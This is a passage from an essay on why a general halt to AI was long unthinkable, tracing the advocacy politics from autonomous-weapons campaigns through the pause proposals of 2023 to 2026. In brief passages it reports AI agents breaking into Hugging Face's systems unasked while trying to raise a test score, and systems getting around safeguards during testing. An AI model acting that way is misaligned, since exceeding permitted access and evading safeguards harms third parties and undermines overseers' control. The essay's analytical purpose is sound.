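The uranium case also shows that a cause can get some official attention without the two gatekeepers. Smaller groups formed a coalition against uranium weapons in 2003, and Belgium banned them in 2007. Since then, the UN General Assembly has regularly passed resolutions on them, despite opposition from the United States, Britain and France. But the resolutions mostly ask for information and research, and the campaign did not get states to negotiate a ban.

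For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) later held focus groups on how campaigners choose causes. The participants, who worked on protecting civilians from war and other dangers, named five kinds of influence: the person promoting an issue, the organisation considering it, the wider political situation, the issue's features, and relations among the organisations in the network. When they judged particular proposals, they brought up the last two far more consistently than the others. Gatekeepers evidently consider a cause's features, so the theory cannot entirely replace the other explanations. It adds that a few organisations make the judgement, and that they also consider what their partners and rivals are doing.

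### How autonomous weapons found a sponsor

Some academics had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2004. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had never run a campaign, began asking governments to agree on a code of conduct. Two years later he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They sought support from the large disarmament organisations, as Bob's theory predicts. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who draw partly on Carpenter's research, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both rejected the subject as "too science-fiction". In the spring of 2011 no campaigning organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

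In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech on new military technology. The next month Human Rights Watch mentioned them in an internal planning memo. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British group, became the first such organisation to call publicly for a ban on them. On 17 November, representatives of seven groups met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, and two days later Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity*.

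That day Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that killer robots would now move to the centre of the disarmament agenda. She called the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC the "single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent. Her prediction was right. The campaign opened five months later, and 29 organisations had joined by mid-May 2013, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. That November, CCW members agreed to discuss the weapons.

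The report also made the proposal clearer. Earlier critics had often confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones, and had objected to them for many reasons, including that they would make wars more likely. Human Rights Watch distinguished three kinds of weapons: those that need a person to approve each attack, those that a person can only override, and those that attack without any human involvement. It concentrated on the last kind and on the danger to civilians. Opponents took the report seriously enough to answer it in detail. Schmitt (2013), one of the military lawyers who thought a ban unnecessary, published a reply in a Harvard law journal early that year.

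The weapons had hardly changed between 2009, when campaigners thought them too fanciful, and 2013, when dozens of groups wanted to ban them. This is the best evidence that sponsorship matters, though other things were changing too. American drone strikes had made remote killing a familiar subject. Armed forces had also begun to take autonomous weapons seriously for their own reasons. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, but officials had been preparing it since well before then. Diplomats might have discussed autonomous weapons anyway, but probably later, and perhaps without a proposal for a ban.

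### Did the gatekeepers lead or follow?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that sponsors matter but doubt that gatekeepers were in charge. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, since he said these systems were not yet weapons and asked his audience to consider whether the systems might spare civilians. Mary Wareham, a campaigner at Human Rights Watch, says the planning memo circulated there for about a year "with no particular urgency". The organisation started work on its report only after Article 36 had called for a ban.

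The campaign to ban landmines had followed a similar course. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, formed its steering committee in October 1992. The ICRC, the most respected authority on the subject, joined later. It had preferred mines that would destroy themselves after a war, and did not endorse a ban until February 1994.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give two reasons why this happens. First, organisations compete to influence an issue, and those that join early can decide what the campaign asks for. A large organisation may therefore join a cause it would not have chosen, to stop others from defining it. Second, disarmament campaigners often have closer ties to colleagues in other organisations than to their current employer. They know the treaties, the diplomats and one another, and when a campaign ends they look for another that can use the same skills.

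Richard Moyes, who had worked on mines and cluster munitions, said in 2008 that he was interested in a campaign against autonomous weapons, but he found little support where he worked. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster munitions, founded Article 36 to work on any weapon they thought needed attention. Wareham had worked on landmines, small arms and cluster munitions for three organisations before she helped launch the campaign against killer robots. Seven of the eight groups on its first steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or were run by people who had been.

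Sharkey had wanted a code of conduct, and his committee favoured regulation, which would have meant arguing about sensors and degrees of autonomy. The landmine veterans had experience in demanding complete bans to protect civilians, which may explain why they asked for one. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told the researchers. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament."

The theory explains the date less well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that new campaigns start when old ones free up staff and money, which fits with the treaty on cluster munitions coming into force in 2010. But they also report that campaigns against nuclear weapons and against bombing in towns were already under way in 2013, and that all three campaigns were short of funds. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with campaigners, who may remember their own part as larger than it was.

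The two accounts disagree about who led, but in both, autonomous weapons succeeded as a campaign issue because experienced campaigners took them up. They would have found a halt to AI in general much harder to take up, because their expertise was in the laws of war and their contacts were diplomats who dealt with weapons, and most AI was not a weapon.

### Metzinger's moratorium

Thomas Metzinger's proposal helps to show what happens to a narrow ban without a sponsor. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. Metzinger argued that nobody can calculate the risk of creating machines that suffer, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering. Such machines might one day far outnumber people, and he thought it would be wrong to take a risk of that size without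 being able to estimate it.

Metzinger proposed that a machine could suffer only if it met four conditions. It would have to be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be capable of states that it wants to avoid. It would also have to experience those states as simply real, without recognising them as products of its own processing. Engineers might eventually learn to build conscious machines that did not meet all four conditions and so could not suffer. He therefore wanted governments to fund research alongside the ban and revise its terms as knowledge improved, which could mean lifting it before 2050 or extending it.

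Metzinger presented the idea in a lecture at the European Parliament in 2017, and from 2018 to 2020 he sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI. By his account, the group briefly discussed artificial suffering and then "deliberately purged" it from the final documents, along with superintelligence and machines that make their own moral judgements. He blamed industry lobbyists, who thought that discussing long-term risks would spoil their marketing, but added that many well-meaning members did not see the point either. "Purged" is a little strong, because the guidelines still mention such concerns in a footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic.

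According to one participant, the committee dropped a narrow worry about machines suffering and a very broad one about superintelligence at the same time, apparently because both seemed remote and inconvenient. This is only one member's view of a large committee, but it suggests that breadth was not the reason for excluding these subjects.

Philosophers discussed the moratorium more than officials did. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls the argument for it a category mistake, like saying that spring is happy. He says it applies what we know about living creatures to imaginary machines, which is acceptable as speculation but not as grounds for a ban. He accepts the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development. His objection is somewhat unfair, because Metzinger claimed only that nobody could rule out artificial suffering,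 and he explicitly allowed for conscious machines that do not suffer. But it shows why a large organisation would have hesitated to endorse the idea.

No gatekeeper appears to have adopted the moratorium. None was an obvious candidate, since Human Rights Watch protects people and animal welfare groups protect animals. Metzinger observed that conscious machines have no political representation in any country. The case fits the gatekeeper theory, but it doesn't distinguish that theory from the explanation based on victims, because gatekeepers have good reason to avoid a cause without demonstrable victims.

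### Why those who feared AI did not ask for a halt

By 2022, a general halt had natural supporters in a well-funded community of researchers, writers and donors who thought AI might cause human extinction. Most worked on making advanced AI safe, and many were close to the companies building it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

In an August 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many of these people read, described the arrangement as odd, comparing it to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing the most to advance AI. People who wanted more time to make AI safe might instead have treated the companies as opponents and lobbied for the kind of burdensome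 regulation that had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in Europe.

Alexander then gave three reasons against this, which Grace summarises. A campaign would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful ones would get there first. Preventing this would require a worldwide agreement, and some governments are hard to deal with. A campaign would also betray friends in the industry, whose goodwill helped ensure that AI companies took safety seriously.

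Grace's essay that December was a long reply to these reasons and others she had heard in conversation. She agreed with another writer that there was a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Talk of slowing AI made people think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could equally mean persuading companies to agree on when to delay a product. Some disliked being on the same side as the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Others hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their lives, or felt uncomfortable obstructing somebody else's work.

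Grace answered the argument about arms races with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, but takes the other's ten units if the other doesn't build. In a second version, both players lose everything if either builds. In a third, building brings an even chance of that outcome, and otherwise the first version's rules apply. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss.

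| Version | Both build | You build alone | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Building always destroys both | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Even chance of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the ordinary arms race, your best choice is to build, whether or not your rival does. If building always destroys both players, your best choice is never to build. If the chance of destruction is even, your best choice is to do what your rival does. When your rival builds, you lose 6 by building and 10 by holding back. When your rival holds back, you lose 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Two players who trusted each other could therefore both stop.

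With these numbers, building alone is a bad bet only if the chance of disaster is above 45 per cent, and few researchers were that pessimistic. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction cost 100 units instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. Grace said her numbers were made up, and her point was only that people should not assume they are in an arms race without calculating the payoffs.

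Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between making AI more powerful and making it safe, and safety research partly benefits the rival. In one example, unsafe AI had a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival cared only about speed. Putting everything into safety and letting the rival win was still the better choice in the model, because half of the safety work would carry over to the rival's system.

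Other people told Grace that slowing AI was futile because it would gain a few years at most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, thought that if the leading companies held back, others would destroy the world a little later. Grace replied that an extra year would be worth having because it would give safety researchers more time, and because governments and public opinion can change quickly, as they did when the pandemic began in early 2020. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies might be enough to slow AI considerably.

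She was less sympathetic to the argument about friendship. Many AI researchers thought their own work might be catastrophic, so asking them to be careful was hardly an attack on them. Even if the companies would see a campaign as a betrayal, people outside the AI safety community could run it. On Luddism, she argued that a person can reject one dangerous technology, such as radioactive toothpaste, without opposing the rest.

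Grace tentatively supported slowing AI. Her evidence that the public would listen was thin, since it came mostly from chats with drivers and other strangers. One reader replied that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, gave a stronger reply. He argued that a slowdown could make it easier for a dangerous AI to take over later. While companies held back, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. A dangerous system built after the delay could then run on less hardware and would have access to much more of it. Shah also expected any restrictions to fall mainly on companies that admitted they were building general AI, while others could say they were only making useful tools. He preferred to spend his limited time on making AI safe.

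Shah's first objection applies mostly to a halt that stops only large training runs. A halt that also limited chip production and research on methods would leave less unused potential, but it would be even harder to agree on. His objections also show that some people kept quiet about a halt because they thought it was a bad idea, regardless of whether it could happen.

### The rehearsal argument

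The Future of Life Institute was the organisation best placed to ask for a halt before 2023, because it worried about general AI, had the attention of leading researchers and already campaigned for a ban on one kind of AI. In 2020 it told sceptics in the AI safety community that it spent so much effort on autonomous weapons partly because swarms of small armed drones could become cheap weapons of mass destruction. It also regarded a treaty on autonomous weapons as practice for governing general AI.

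If companies or governments raced to build general AI, they would probably neglect safety, so the world would need a way to agree on limits. Most AI policy forums, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, deliberately left out military questions. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bring armed forces into the discussion and show that countries could avoid a race. It was also the easiest place to start, because most AI researchers opposed the weapons, the public disliked them and no strong lobby yet defended them.

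One sceptic thought general AI was quite likely to come from companies that wanted to sell services or do science, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Others worried that a vague or useless rule would turn AI developers against regulation and use up goodwill needed later. Another objection was that a requirement for human control might achieve nothing if it meant a bored official pressing "confirm" all day. The institute replied that one agreement usually makes the next one easier, but conceded that the weapons treaty would be less relevant if general AI came from private companies.

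The institute's campaign for a narrow ban has not produced the precedent it hoped for, since there is still no treaty. But the institute's reasoning explains much about the years before 2023. It believed the world would eventually need rules for general AI, and it campaigned for a narrow ban first because it thought it could win.

### Did silence make a halt unthinkable, or the reverse?

The people who might have sponsored a halt may have stayed silent because it was hopeless. Many of the reasons Grace heard were predictions of failure. The Future of Life Institute's choice of an easier target also supports this explanation, as does evidence from Carpenter's focus groups that organisations consider an issue's features before adopting it. If this were the whole explanation, the lack of sponsors would add very little to the account, because the obstacles to a halt would have kept them away.

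But campaigners sometimes take up hopeless causes. People campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades with little prospect that the nuclear powers would give them up. Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons even though the main military powers were likely to resist it. Long odds did not generally deter the AI safety community either. As Grace points out, many of its members had spent years trying to design a superhuman machine that would be reliably good, which is at least as ambitious as persuading governments to slow down. They seem to have been more pessimistic about political obstacles than technical ones, perhaps because most of them were better at mathematics than at politics.

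A proposal's prospects also depend on who supports it. In 2009 an experienced campaigner could reasonably have called a ban on killer robots hopeless, because no large organisation wanted one. By May 2013 that had changed, although the technology was much the same. Each organisation that supported the ban had made it less risky for the next to join. A proposal can look hopeless partly because each potential supporter is waiting for another to back it first.

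The obstacles to a general halt and the lack of a campaign for one probably reinforced each other. The obstacles were greater than those facing any narrow ban, and would have put off many sponsors. Without a campaign, nobody found out how officials would respond. Bill Joy had approached a scientific academy in 2000, apparently without result. Human Rights Watch turned down a proposal from Sharkey and his colleagues, but could reconsider it a few years later. There is no record that anyone asked Human Rights Watch, or an organisation of similar standing, to campaign for a halt to AI.

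## Do the pause proposals since 2023 fit the explanation?

Three months after Katja Grace described a near-taboo on slowing AI, an organisation that governments already knew publicly asked for a pause. What has happened since is a rough test of the explanations given so far. If a general halt was unthinkable because few people believed in the danger, nobody could point to a victim, no law applied and the cost was enormous, it should have become thinkable only as some of those conditions changed. If it became thinkable without any of them changing, the earlier silence probably had more to do with the lack of a sponsor.

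### Was the 2023 letter a general halt made narrower?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

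This was a general halt, since it covered the most capable systems whatever their use. But the institute had removed much of what made a halt hard to propose. The letter says it does not call for "a pause on AI development in general", and it encourages work to make existing systems more accurate and reliable. The pause clearly did not apply to software that governments already used, such as a tax office's.

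The institute also tried to graft its proposal onto earlier restrictions. A footnote lists human cloning, the genetic modification of human embryos, gain-of-function research and eugenics as things that society had already held back. Gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, is probably the closest parallel, because the US government stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017 while officials wrote new rules. For legal precedent, the letter cites the OECD's non-binding AI principles, under which AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks.

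The limit was still hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell exactly which systems were more powerful. Fortune (2023) also noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not yet training a successor, but it was hard to tell whether it was holding back or was simply between products. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

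Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded that they shared some of the concerns, and asked for a world summit. At a US Senate hearing in May, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. Within two months, an organisation was backing a halt and a senior legislator had rejected one. No earlier proposal is known to have got that far. But the summit that Britain held in November was about understanding and testing advanced AI, and a pause was not among its aims.

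The only feature that had clearly changed since Grace's essay was how believable the danger seemed. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the letter is dated 22 March. Nobody could yet name a victim whom a halt would have saved, and no new law had made a halt easier to demand.

### A ban on something that does not exist yet

The Future of Life Institute returned in October 2025 with a much shorter text, which asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that people could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans and names Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter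 counted five Nobel laureates among them and considered the group the broadest ever to sign a letter on AI safety. By 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed.

One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The ban was stricter because it had no end date and would be lifted only if two conditions were met, which might never happen. But it also meant giving up less, because nobody had a superintelligence. Supporters could promise that all the useful products would stay legal, much as Sweden had done with lasers.

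The assurance is less convincing for AI. An engineer knows whether a laser is meant to blind people, but a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training it, and the research that might lead to superintelligence is largely the same research that leads to next year's product. The name "superintelligence" has also become less useful for showing what a ban would cover. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "AI". A ban on superintelligence would now sound to an American official like a ban on all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

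### What did the public want?

Polls since 2023 have found more support for slowing AI than the 2018 survey, whose respondents were almost evenly divided, though the questions differ. The polling company YouGov asked Americans about a pause within days of the letter. Soon afterwards, the research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question, but also told people that some experts disagreed. That summer YouGov ran a survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll with the 2025 statement, and a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reproduces the main figures.

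| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | About 20,800 American adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which over 1,000 technology leaders had requested | 69 per cent in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 American adults | A pause on some AI research, with views on both sides | 51 per cent in favour, 25 per cent against |
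| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Whether to slow down or speed up AI development | 72 per cent slow down, 8 per cent speed up |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64 per cent not until it is proven safe, or never; 5 per cent for fast, unregulated development |

The 18-point gap between the first two polls suggests that many people had no settled view and were influenced by the endorsement. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who never want it. Two of the four polls came from organisations that wanted a particular answer. Even so, supporters of slowing down outnumbered opponents in every poll, including in the spring of 2023, when Congress had no pause bill to consider.

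### How far had a slowdown got by the end of 2026?

In the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to do this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own model training. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

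Dario Amodei of Anthropic then proposed a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. He now thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

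On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggested legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposal would deliberately slow the development of the most capable systems, so it counts here as the mildest kind of halt, though he evidently does not regard it as one.

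Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants governments to go much further. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. His group estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Companies rarely sponsor restraints on themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. After the company suggested a global brake on AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. But a sponsor's motives do not affect whether officials have to respond. Officials could ignore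 Human Rights Watch more easily than a company that government agencies had come to rely on.

The UN put general AI risk on its agenda, but not a halt. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Norway and Finland began a call for control of the most advanced models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by November. The signatories want mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The United States and China were not among the first signatories (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026)).

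On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His technology envoy had said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres said the aim was not to stop innovation, but he also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which is close to Amodei's position.

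The same day, Guterres called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill and repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The next day he asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The old difference was still visible in late 2026, when the head of the UN wanted a ban on one use of AI and a voluntary framework for the technology as a whole.

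Trump never supported a slowdown, but he kept having to talk about the danger that would justify one, and his tone changed several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he had six companies sign a one-page accord that relies mainly on self-policing, though it leaves room for later laws. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

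The slowdown also came before a court on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The lawyers and judge do not have to decide whether slowing AI is wise, but they do have to treat it as something companies might actually do.

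Legislators have produced less. The closest proposal to a halt in Congress is a bill for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It has not passed, and both sponsors are on the left of the Democratic caucus, so their backing is weak evidence of wider support. A different moratorium, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

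| Proposal | Established sponsor | Official agenda or text | Official answer | In force? | Thinkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the most capable AI | Anthropic, and staff at other laboratories | UN talks on AI risk, but no text requiring a slowdown | Statements by Guterres and Trump | Only one company's delay | Yes, just |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | None known | None known | No | Partly |
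| Stopping all AI development | None known | None known | None known | No | No |
| Moratorium on data centres | Residents' groups and some legislators | Local ballots and a bill in Congress | Votes | In some places | Yes |

### Which features had changed?

Belief in the danger changed most. In 2022 officials could dismiss a machine that acted against its makers' wishes as science fiction, but by the autumn of 2026 they had a documented case. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) opens by describing AI systems that got around safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities. The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it made a distant danger look real, as the news of the laser weapons had in 1995.

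AI also came to have named victims, but as with the earlier victims, their cases led to narrow restrictions aimed at the specific harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional people, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after his death. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. A month later senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for children, and Character.AI announced that under-18s could no longer have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

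Consumer protection law had the same effect. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). These officials could act without a new statute. But a company can satisfy a consumer protection law by changing its product or what it says about the product, without having to stop training models.

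New laws have also made a halt easier to define, though this change has drawn less notice. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 33 times as many as GPT-3 required. California passed a safety law for the largest models in 2025. Neither law limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but they give officials a working definition of the most advanced systems, which a supporter of a halt would have had to invent in 2022.

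The cost of a halt rose enormously after 2022. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in its public share offering in November 2026, nearly as much as all private investment in AI in 2022. Basu reports that in its prospectus the company laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet the idea of a slowdown gained its most powerful sponsors in these years, some of whom owned large stakes in the industry. We would expect a slowdown to have become less thinkable if cost determined what people could propose.

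Cost does seem to have affected which restraints anyone adopted. So far the restraints on AI in general are a six-week delay and an accord in which companies police themselves. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, so investors apparently did not expect it to cost them much, although shares can move for many reasons in one day. Some in the industry do not accept even these restraints; the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

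Rivalry with China changed little. Amodei still argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and Trump accepted guardrails only if America kept up. But in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which implies that neither thought the danger came only from the other side's AI.

### Why did voters turn against data centres?

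The clearest official decisions against AI's growth came from towns and counties. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of the centres won nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

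A data centre is about as general as AI infrastructure can be, since the same building can be used to train a language model, answer questions about homework and run software that has nothing to do with AI. These votes therefore show that breadth alone does not make a restraint unthinkable. But the voters were restricting a building, and they had nearly everything that campaigners for a general halt had lacked. The people affected lived nearby and could show their electricity bills. Local governments already had the power to decide what anybody builds on a piece of land. A town that refused a data centre might lose tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents could go on using AI as before.

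Votes against data centres are poor evidence of support for a halt to AI. People could vote against a data centre without believing that AI might cause extinction, and many who did probably use chatbots. The votes also come from places where opponents were organised enough to put the question on the ballot, so they do not show how the average American town would vote.

Enough of these votes could still slow AI down. Developers needed no licence to train a model in 2022, so nobody could block AI by withholding approval, as Europe had done with genetically modified crops, but they do need a permit to build a data center. For now, if one town refuses, a developer can go to another town or another country, and the president supports more construction (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026)). The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would apply the same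 restraint nationally, so developers could no longer just move to another town. That would turn many local land-use disputes into something close to a general halt.

### Did chatbots and famous scientists do the work?

A simpler account is that AI became impressive, eminent people said it was dangerous, and politicians listened. The dates support it. Hundreds of millions of people tried chatbots in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. The same month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei attributed his change of mind to what the models could do.

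Warnings from scientists were not enough by themselves. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and newspapers around the world reported it, but no government had to respond to a proposal for a halt. Better AI was not enough either. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and early 2025, yet official interest in safety fell. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Interest recovered strongly in 2026, after AI agents did something alarming that nobody had told them to do.

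This simpler account overlaps with the one based on features, because capable chatbots mattered largely by making the danger easier to believe in, which is one of the features. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the other features matter, and the evidence on that is mixed. A slowdown became thinkable even though there was no victim it would have saved and its cost was rising, as the simpler account would predict. But that account does not explain why the teenagers' deaths led to rules about children, or why the voters who stopped something were the ones with a zoning law.

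It is impossible to tell from the record how much each change contributed, because too many happened together. In March 2023, a much better model, a well-connected sponsor and a list of famous signatories appeared within about two weeks. In 2026, the breach at Hugging Face coincided with faster progress inside the laboratories, large share sales and an American election campaign. No country got chatbots without also getting the warnings, so comparing countries can't separate their effects.

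The order of events in 2026 helps only a little in explaining why officials responded. The breach and the employees' statement were both public by the end of July, Amodei's essay followed in mid-September, and Trump and Guterres were talking about the danger within days. Officials may have responded because powerful sponsors had finally spoken, or the breach may have frightened everyone, starting with the people who understood it best.
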